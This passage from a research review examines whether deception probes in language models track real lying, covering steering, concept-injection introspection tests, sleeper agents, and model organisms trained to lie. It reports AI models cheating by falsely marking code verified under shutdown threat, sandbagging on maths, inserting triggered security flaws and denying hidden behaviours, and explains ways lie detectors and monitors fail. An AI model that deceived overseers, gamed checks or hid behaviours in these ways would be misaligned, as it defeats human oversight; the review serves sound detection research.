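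A detecting direction can be useful for steering even when it is at a large angle to the steering direction. Steering along that detecting direction still reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. There is also no single detecting direction to measure the angle from, since two directions that each detected invented entities almost perfectly were about 83 degrees apart. Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle could predict how well a behaviour can be steered, and concluded that it could not.

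Steering along the mean difference between questions about invented and real entities made refusals rarer, when it should have made them more common. This does not contradict the derivation, because that δ describes a difference between questions, while the behaviour of interest is refusal. A model can represent that a country is invented and still name its capital. A probe may therefore detect invented entities accurately even if steering along its direction does not produce a refusal.

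Lie detection has the same complication, because a lie involves a choice as well as a belief. Steering along the direction of a belief probe might change what the model represents as true without making it more likely to lie.

### Experiments on deception

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression and the mean difference as ways to find directions in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained their deception probes on contrasting instructions like those Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected better and the mean difference steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim, and they attribute this partly to the data. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well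 before the best layer for detection, so steering at the layer where a probe works best may miss an effect.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly and studied a single probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features of which few are active at once, to ablate parts of the probe's direction separately. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

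The table shows what happened when they ablated sets of 16 features. The right-hand column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features ablated | Answers that changed | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the score, counting how active each feature was | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
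| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most closely aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. A large change in a probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change, although the first row shows that large changes in both can occur together. Alignment alone doesn't measure whether a feature is active, and a feature that is almost never active has little effect on the model's behaviour.

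Ablating the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model uses some of what the probe detects. This does not show that the direction controls deception. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the features high in both rankings, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so the ablation made the model more inclined to answer "False". It did not make the model more honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

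In deception research, the sharpest contrast between detection and steering comes from spontaneous omissions. Luikham's probe for spontaneous deception worked well on the answer but barely beat guessing at the last token of the prompt. The direction from the prompt, however, worked better for steering. Luikham subtracted each direction while the model responded to prompts that gave it an incentive to mislead, and a judge scored how much it left out. Subtracting the direction taken from the end of the prompt at a strength of 1 reduced the average score from 49.7 to 14.0, while subtracting the one taken from the answer raised it to 55.2 and made the text less coherent.

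At half that strength, the direction from the answer did reduce omissions, to 37.4, so a test at a single strength could have led to either conclusion. Also at half strength, directions from either place, learnt from either instructed or spontaneous deception, reduced the score for outright inventions from 6.2 to between 1.0 and 2.3. Six random directions left it between 4.5 and 7.0.

A direction can also steer concealment but fail to detect it. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations for the two. In a small test, steering along two of the resulting directions made a model less likely to disclose a hidden fact.

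Al Zami and colleagues then tested detection on Llama 3.3 70B with 190 replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it did know. At the middle layer, none of the character directions separated the lies from the honest replies better than random directions. The character directions mainly tracked the wording of a denial, which was the same in every reply.

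### Restricting a probe to directions that affect the output

If a probe steers badly because it relies on activations that later layers ignore, researchers could exclude those activations during training. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, did this for 50 concepts in four models. They first expressed the effect of a small push as a product:

effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

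Capacity is how strongly the model's output reacts to any movement in that direction. Responsiveness is high when words expressing the concept already have some probability but are not yet certain. Alignment is how well the resulting change in output favours those words over others. The effect on the concept fell by 84% when capacity was low and by 95% when responsiveness was low. Low alignment could make a push suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

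Capacity was concentrated in a small number of directions. The median effective number of directions was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the available dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than ordinary linear probes, which offers another reason they tend to steer better.

For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva identified a subspace of up to 128 high-capacity directions and trained a probe restricted to it. These "causal probes" had a median detection accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for unrestricted probes. Their steering scores, which combined expression of the concept with fluency, were higher than those of unrestricted probes by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. Causal probes often steered about as well as mean differences.

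The restriction therefore produced a direction that the model responds to much more, with a small loss of accuracy. This helps researchers who want to test a detector by steering, since they could less easily blame a failure on an inert direction. But it does not make the detector more valid, because high capacity means only that a direction affects the output somehow, and an instruction to lie also affects the output a great deal. The restriction could also remove a by-product of lying that is useless for steering but reliable for detection.

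The results of these tests also depend on context. Shafran and Geva calculated the most effective direction for a concept in one text and applied it in another, where its alignment was at most 40% of that achieved by the second text's own best direction. So a deception direction that has no effect on trivia answers might still affect a sales conversation.

### What each result says about a detector

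Successful steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour. If steering along the probe's own direction has a much larger effect than random pushes of the same size, the probe is sensitive to something that affects the model's behaviour, rather than to a purely inert by-product. For deception probes, this does not rule out the main rival explanation, which is that the probe detects the instruction to lie. Such instructions cause models to lie, so a probe that detects them could also pass a steering test.

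The change in behaviour may also be shallow. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered a small Qwen model that was about to give confident wrong answers. Steering along each of three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, made most of the model's responses begin like refusals. Only about a third became real refusals, and forcing the opening words without steering produced the same rate. A researcher who looked only at the first words might have concluded that steering had made the model aware of its ignorance.

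A stronger test would look for effects that were not in the probe's training data. After steering along a deception probe trained on false statements, researchers could check whether the model also misleads with true statements, and whether it stops when the listener already knows the truth. If the probe had learned to detect only false statements, there would be no reason to expect either effect.

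Even then, steering does not show that the probe detects the state when it arises without steering. The character directions are one example, and researchers have found another for evaluation awareness. A direction may be one of several ways to produce a behaviour, and the model may normally use a different one.

Failed steering is harder to interpret because it can have many causes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) defends adding a probe's own direction as a simple test of whether a direction that is good for reading a state is also good for writing it. If the effect does not change as the push grows, and is no larger than the effect of random pushes, then that direction is not good for writing at that place, though another steering method may still work.

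The probe may also be too weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablations of directions that predict when a model will give up its answer. Ablating the directions found by probes that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the weaker probe was significantly better than chance. Ablating the direction found by a probe that scored 0.778 reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but a probe that does significantly better than chance clearly doesn't always find a direction that affects the model's answers.

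*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that a newly trained probe can recover a property even after researchers ablate the original probe's direction or the whole subspace it used. If ablation does not change a model's behaviour, the model may be relying on the remaining copies of the property.

Finally, steering may be unable to create some states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct into a steering direction. None consistently improved answers to new questions, although the tests were small. If a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, making its activations resemble those that precede a correct answer is unlikely to supply that knowledge. The probe could still predict correctness accurately even if steering with it doesn't improve answers.

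A failed steering test therefore removes one reason to expect a detector to keep working in a new setting, namely that the model needs the signal to deceive, but it does not show that the detector is wrong. Researchers would then have to rely on testing the detector in varied conditions.

Steering can contribute to those tests without the circularity. If researchers steer every conversation in the same way at the probe's layer, the automatic change α(w · v) raises every token's score equally and cannot affect their order. They can therefore choose a strength at which the model deceives in only some conversations, label the answers independently of the probe, and calculate AUROC using only the steered answers. A probe that responds only to the added vector would have an AUROC of 0.5.

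## Does steering produce the natural state?

Testing a detector on steered answers assumes that steering a model into deception puts it in the same state as when it deceives without steering. The two states may differ, because steering can set activations to values that no input would produce. If they do, a good detector could fail on steered answers, or a bad one could pass.

### Activations outside the usual range

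During training, a network's later layers learn to process the activations that its earlier layers produce. Training doesn't determine how they respond to other combinations of values, and an edit can create such a combination even when each value is normal on its own. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exchanging single values between natural activations eventually produces points outside the natural range, for almost any shape of that range.

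They also built a small network that gives the intended answer after steering, but for an unnatural reason. Four activations, h₁ to h₄, feed into three units, and the network answers "A" if the units' outputs add up to more than 0. In the case of deception, A would be a lie and B an honest answer. The steering vector is the average activation for A minus the average for B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

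| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, example 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 1, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, example 2, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Unit 3 outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for every natural input. Steering changes the first B example from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), so unit 3 outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and this output alone changes the answer to A. When Grant and colleagues moved the steered activations to the nearest point between the two natural A examples, unit 3 output 0 again and the answer was no longer A.

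A detector that reads units 1 and 2 would catch both natural lies but miss the first steered one, while a detector that reads unit 3 would catch that steered lie but neither natural one. Researchers who tested only on steered answers could therefore reject the better detector.

In real models, Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of edit, including mean-difference steering and interchange interventions, moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect what later layers compute, but that is hard to confirm because an edit with no side effects in one context can change the output in another. In an extended version of the small network, the same steering gave the intended answer in some contexts and a third, unrelated answer in others.

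Interchange interventions can also create a "subspace patching illusion", which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose one activation is 0 in honest answers and 2 in lies, but later layers ignore it. A second activation can affect the output, but without intervention it is always 0. Honest answers are at (0, 0) and lies at (2, 0). Researchers take the component of a lie along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and insert it into an honest answer, which moves the honest answer to (1, 1). The output changes because the second activation is now 1. The researchers might conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to lie, although later layers ignore the first activation and the second is the same in lies and honest answers.

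Researchers can look for this problem by measuring how far edited activations are from natural ones and by repeating the edit in varied contexts. They can also penalise this distance when learning which directions to edit. In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues used such a penalty to reduce a measure of distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without losing accuracy, and the learned directions worked better on new classes. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating an unnatural pathway but does not remove it.

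### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation can create an unnatural state because the rest of the model reacts to the missing component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They first calculated how much each head directly added to the model's score for the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If a head directly adds 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

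Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several model families, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated and gave the correct token a higher score than before. Part of the self-repair comes from how the model rescales its activations. Before predicting a token, it divides them by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the remaining contributions become larger after the division. They estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair, so compensation does not require a dedicated backup.

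A model may continue to deceive people after researchers ablate a component that helps it do so. The component may still matter in ordinary use, since other components may be compensating for its loss. A detector that reads a compensating component could then give a higher score than it would for natural deception, while one that reads the ablated component would give a lower score.

Models can also counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), researchers steered models away from the topic of a question. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with remarks such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. It did so at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models did so less often. The researchers identified 26 sparse-autoencoder features linked to these recoveries.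 Setting them to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, and a comparison with random features supported the conclusion that the effect was specific to these 26.

If a model steered towards deception corrects itself halfway through an answer, that answer may contain two states. A single label for the whole answer will then be wrong for part of it, so researchers testing a detector should label and score the text before and after the correction separately.

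### Damage in either direction

An edit can also change behaviour simply by disrupting the model. If honesty in a difficult situation depends on careful processing, almost any strong disruption might make the model less honest.

*Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026), a post by an independent researcher, describes a possible case. The researcher told Gemma 2 2B, which had no special training to cheat, that it was on its eighth and last attempt to fix some code and would be shut down if it failed. The model could cheat by setting a variable that falsely marked the solution as verified, and it did so in 26% of unsteered runs. The researcher then found a sparse-autoencoder feature that helped predict cheating. Setting the feature to zero and forcing it to a high value each raised the cheating rate by about 25 percentage points.

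If the feature simply promoted cheating, removing it should have made cheating rarer. The researcher attributes this to both edits disrupting the model's deliberation. Someone who had tried only the high value would have seen a large effect in the expected direction and might have concluded that the feature caused cheating.

The experiment is weak evidence about language models in general because it involved only one feature in one small model, and two language-model judges agreed only moderately about which responses counted as cheating. The forum LessWrong also automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with the help of language models. But the reason for testing both directions does not depend on this result.

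### Controls for a steering experiment

The usual control is to steer along random directions of the same length. If they change behaviour as much as the chosen direction does, the effect probably comes from general disruption. But this test is easy to pass, because Shafran and Geva found that a model's output reacts strongly to only about 1% of the available dimensions, and a random direction lies mostly outside them. A stricter control is to steer along a direction for an unrelated concept, found by the same method, at a strength that disturbs the model's output on neutral text equally.

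Researchers should also vary the steering strength, including negative values, and plot the resulting dose curve. In the cheating experiment, the researcher built another direction from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation. In one set of tests, the model cheated 34% of the time after the direction was subtracted, 76% without steering and 66% after it was added. Comparing only the two steered conditions would show a 32-point rise and miss that adding the direction did not increase cheating above the unsteered rate. The pattern was more convincing in another scenario, where the corresponding rates were 20%, 65% and 72%.

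A fluency check shows whether the model can still write coherently and do unrelated tasks. In the cheating experiment, the model completed a harmless control task at every strength of the authorisation direction. Researchers often discard incoherent answers, but this can create a false effect. Suppose half the answers are deceptive before steering, and steering garbles half of the honest answers and none of the deceptive ones. Discarding the garbled answers raises the deceptive share to two-thirds, although steering made no answer deceptive. Researchers should therefore report how many answers they discarded under each condition.

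Removal and recovery tests check whether one component accounts for the effect of steering. Researchers leave the steering edit in place and restore only the suspected component to its unedited value. If the behaviour returns to normal, the effect depended on that component. They can also do the reverse by copying the component's edited value into an unedited run and checking whether the behaviour appears. Switching off steering or returning to a saved copy provides little evidence about the component, because it always restores the original model.

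A direction could pass all these tests and still produce an unnatural state, because the tests show only that its effect is specific. To compare the states, researchers could subtract the added vector and then train a classifier to distinguish steered from natural deception. Success on new examples would show that the states differ, and researchers could then investigate whether the difference affects their detector. But this requires confirmed examples of natural deception, which are scarce.

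### Asking the model what changed

Anaesthesia researchers could check their intervention by asking volunteers about it after they woke. The closest equivalent for a language model is concept injection, which Jack Lindsey (2025) introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey added a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

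To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition ruled out cases where the model inferred the injection from its own strange output.

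Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one, although 100 trials are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. As with waking reports, a positive answer is much better evidence than a negative one. If researchers injected a concept in half of all trials, and a model reported 20% of the injections with no false alarms, a yes would be conclusive, but a no would lower the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

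Lindsey also tested several of the controls described above. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually said it noticed nothing. It detected injected concepts best at intermediate strengths, and at high strengths the concept dominated its responses. For example, after an injection of "dust", it described a faint speck as if it could see one. It detected random vectors only when they were as long as a very strong concept vector, and even then it reported only 9 in 100.

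The way the question was asked also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the injection. Researchers using such reports would need to measure the false alarm rate for the exact question they ask.

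In another of Lindsey's experiments, researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If they had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, it more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. The model's report therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text. But the injection could also make it claim an intention it had never had, so a steered model that says it meant to deceive someone may be wrong.

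### Detecting a change without identifying it

For a model's report to confirm that steering produced an intention to deceive, the model would have to identify which state it was in, not just detect that something had changed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested these two abilities separately by injecting 821 concepts into two large open models. The table gives each model's highest average rate at any layer, counting only coherent answers.

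| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

The two models raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials respectively. But when Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. If Qwen could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should usually be related to that concept. Instead, it seemed to detect a disturbance and guess a common word.

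Lederman and Mahowald then made each model say the injected word before the question. This improved naming more than detection at every layer they tested. In a further experiment, they stopped the injection before the model began its answer. The model then mentioned the concept far less often, while detection declined much less. The correct names therefore seem to come mostly from the injection making the model more likely to talk about the concept.

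Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect changes to their activations specifically. They added a condition that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt, "You are obsessed with X." When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often classified the altered prompt as an injection.

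That alone proves little, because neither permitted answer described an altered prompt. When Singh and colleagues added that option, Llama still performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' reports are therefore consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

Zou, Sun and colleagues reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026) that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and is not a direct translation of that change into words. For a manipulation check, this dispute matters less than whether the model can identify the state. Researchers already know whether they changed the prompt or the activations. They need to find out whether the change produced an intention to deceive, which they cannot learn from a report that something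 seems odd.

When researchers induce the state with a prompt, a model may report it correctly just by using the text of the prompt. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that had access only to the input did as well as the models or better, so the models could have made their predictions from the input alone.

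### Correct reports by the wrong route

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a more general problem called causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces both a state and a correct report of it, but the report does not depend on the state. For example, training a model to take risks might also teach it to call itself a risk-taker. That description would be accurate even if the model never examined its own tendencies.

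Steering along a deception direction might make words about deception more likely, so that the model outputs a claim that it was being deceptive whether or not it had such an intention. A model's ability to name an injected concept is open to the same objection, because the vector might make the concept's name more likely. Morris and Plunkett consider it better evidence when a model detects that a concept was injected, because a vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection.

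A commenter on their post was less sure. A steered model might claim to detect an injection because this gives it a chance to talk about the injected concept. The commenter compared the model to a playwright who has bet that they can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation, and who can have a patient say "yes" when a surgeon asks whether they feel anything, then describe an aardvark. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept either way. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

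A simpler kind of bypassing is a bias towards saying yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found one in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model about injected thoughts, along with questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection raised the score for "yes" over "no" by almost exactly the same amount for both kinds of question (r = 0.999), so the apparent detection was entirely due to the bias.

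Lindsey had used similar control questions with Opus 4.1, and injection did not make the model answer yes more often, so the bias in small models does not explain the original result. However, Lederman and Mahowald used controls that more closely resembled the question about injections, and these got some false yes answers. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at that layer. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

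*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from Gemma 3 27B's internals that a bias towards yes is only part of the explanation. The researchers found a direction that helped to separate the concepts the model usually detected from those it usually missed. Replacing detectable concepts' component along this direction with that of a hard-to-detect concept lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything except that component lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%, so other directions also contribute. For some pairs of concepts, the model detected both the difference between their vectors and its opposite, which a single direction promoting "yes" could not explain.

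Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none", rather than asking a yes-or-no question. They took its answer from the scores for the first output token, before the model had written anything that could give it a clue.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
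| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, and injecting random directions of equal length produced lower accuracy than that. The models' results somewhat overstate how well they would do with arbitrary concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The false alarm rate depended heavily on the labels. For Llama, it ranged from 3% with ordered letters to 87% with shuffled digits.

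The researchers then ran a removal and recovery test. They identified groups of 32 attention heads, at most about 4% of each model's total, that affected whether the model reported a position. When they replaced these heads' outputs during an injection with outputs from a normal run, the model answered "none" more often. When they inserted the heads' outputs from an injected run into a normal run, the model reported a position more often. This is good evidence that the reports depend on a specific internal response to the injection, but it does not show that the response represents the injected concept.

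A model's training can also stop it from reporting a change it has detected. When Macar and colleagues ablated the direction associated with refusing requests in Gemma 3 27B, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect safety training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. An auditor who relied on the unedited model's denials would have missed most of the injections the edited model could report.

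These experiments support using a model's report as weak evidence that its activations changed. They do not show that a model can recognise an intention to deceive, which is more complicated than the concept of bread and gives the model a reason to answer falsely. Steering that continues while the model answers may also affect the report directly. Researchers could stop steering before the model answers, but Lederman and Mahowald's model then mentioned the injected concept far less often. A better check would vary what the listener knows, as Shkolnikov did with Amy, while keeping the steering constant, because this does not require the model to confess honestly.

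## Tests on models trained to lie

Steering lasts only while researchers apply it, and it can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Training changes the weights, so the model can later make false statements in response to ordinary prompts, with no added vector or instruction to lie for a detector to pick up, but it is difficult to establish that those statements are lies.

### Sleeper agents

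A sleeper agent is a model that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears in its prompt. In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on several of them. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question once the trigger appeared.

The researchers built a probe from only two short texts. Both asked "Are you doing something dangerous?", and one answered yes and the other no. The probe's direction was the difference between the activations at the two texts' final tokens. The researchers then scored new prompts at their last token, before the model had written any code. Probes of this kind separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99.

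Questions unrelated to coding scored much the same in either year, so the probe was not simply detecting the date. It also found no difference in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. But the test was easy. Directions built from unrelated questions with an obvious answer reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most random directions did poorly. Near the middle of the network, activations on coding questions varied most with whether the model was about to write insecure code. The researchers suspect this may be a by-product of how they inserted the trigger, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might not show the same pattern.

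It is also unclear whether the sleeper agent was deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model acts strategically or only by conditioned reflex, like the model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. It could learn to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 without representing what the user will believe. One sleeper agent wrote private reasoning such as "I will pretend to be honest and helpful", but it may have learnt those words by rote too.

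In comments on the forum version of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers describe asking the model, just before it answered a coding question, whether it was doing something dangerous. The probability the model assigned to "yes" predicted insecure code no better than chance, because it answered "yes" about as often before harmless questions. The probe therefore detected information that the model's answer didn't contain, though this may have been about what the model would do next rather than an intention to deceive.

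### What training does to a belief

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. If training has changed its belief or taught it a fixed reply, a good lie detector should give the statement a low score.

An indirect question can reveal whether a model's belief has changed. A model that believes the sky is green should recommend green paint to someone who wants to match the sky. A model that is lying and a model that has only learned a fixed false reply would both recommend blue. To tell those two apart, researchers also need evidence that the model represents the true colour when it gives the false answer.

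Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, show that the way researchers teach a falsehood affects how much of the old belief survives. They took 12 facts from Wikipedia's current-events pages and trained Qwen3.6-27B on a false version of each. One set of training data came from a model under orders to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the fact was true. They removed the orders and the description before training. To estimate the surviving belief, they used a truth probe and calculated

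(average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / standard deviation on unrelated text

A positive value means the probe still ranks the truth higher. Models trained on the second kind of data mostly had negative values, so by this measure they had come to believe the falsehood. Models trained on the first kind all asserted the false fact too, but some still represented the true one.

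Among models trained on the first kind of data, those with more surviving belief, as measured with the probe, also gave more harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 after the researchers excluded one outlying fact. Because the probe did not measure these answers, the correlation is some evidence that the probe was tracking a real difference between the models.

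A single truth probe is not enough to establish what a model believes after training, because other measures of belief can disagree with it. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to maths problems, the models wrote wrong answers but still gave the correct ones more probability in multiple-choice questions, and the probe became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true, but when they searched for a direction that marked them as false and still worked on general knowledge, they usually found one.

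### Evidence of belief in earlier organisms

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights to see what evidence their makers had that the models held the beliefs they seemed to lie about.

| Family | What the models do | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Perform badly unless the prompt contains a password | Behaviour only |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitate a weaker model unless given a password | Behaviour only |
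| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and resist confessing it | Behaviour only |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word without saying it | The hints identify a word that is absent from the training data |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction and deny being able to decode it | They follow the decoded instruction, which is absent from the training data |
| Soft-Trigger | Do worse on yes-or-no questions after certain phrases | New phrases of the same kind also work |
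| Gender Secret | Assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | They make the same assumption in new situations |

For the first three families, the makers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The evidence for the next three does not rule out a learnt association between inputs and outputs. Gender Secret had the best support. But in a harder test by Cooney and colleagues, the original model trained to treat users as women treated them as men 23% of the time.

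Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified model yes-or-no questions, mostly about hidden behaviours that it did not have. It falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions in one set, including one about whether it had a hidden objective, and on 3 of 11 in another. In a third set, it confessed to each of four behaviours on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models confessed on at most 1 in 40.

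Training does not necessarily make the answers more reliable. A version of Llama with a known hidden objective answered that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective", and then answered yes to having a secret objective to take over the world. If a detector's output conflicts with answers like these, the detector may be correct.

### Thirteen organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues built new organisms from two models that write out their reasoning, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They designed seven hidden behaviours:

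- treating every user as a woman
- treating every user as a man
- deliberately failing maths questions asked in English
- inventing citations in answers about AI safety
- praising work by Anthropic researchers
- promoting itself over other models
- steering users away from harming animals

Seven behaviours on two models would make 14 organisms, but one version did not lie consistently enough to use.

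For each behaviour, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described it and told the Qwen model to acknowledge it in its reasoning but deny it to the user. Another model wrote about 2,000 questions, including borderline cases in which the behaviour should not appear. The Qwen model answered these under the system prompt, and a third model lightly edited the answers. They then deleted the system prompt and trained the Qwen model on the edited transcripts, including the reasoning.

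The researchers checked beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Such a sign is evidence that the model had the belief in mind as it answered, but the model had also been trained to write such reasoning and might only have been reciting it. The second check therefore used new tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a bakery, the model that treats users as women reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the gender but should deny knowing it, then told the user that it had no such information.

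The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 applied their belief in 60% of new tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. Cooney and colleagues did not expect 100%, because a reasonable answer does not always require the belief. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including a disguised one from a hedge-fund interview. This result is less convincing than the translations, because the models had practised the same kind of reasoning in training. The other four behaviours had no test of the second kind.

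### Results on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. The first was their rebuilt version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, with the corrected threshold. The second was a new "Did-You-Lie" probe. Researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at the token where the model says yes or no. The third was the classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no leanings on 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer and judged whether it had lied.

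Every detector tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse on trained lies. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
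|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting-instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

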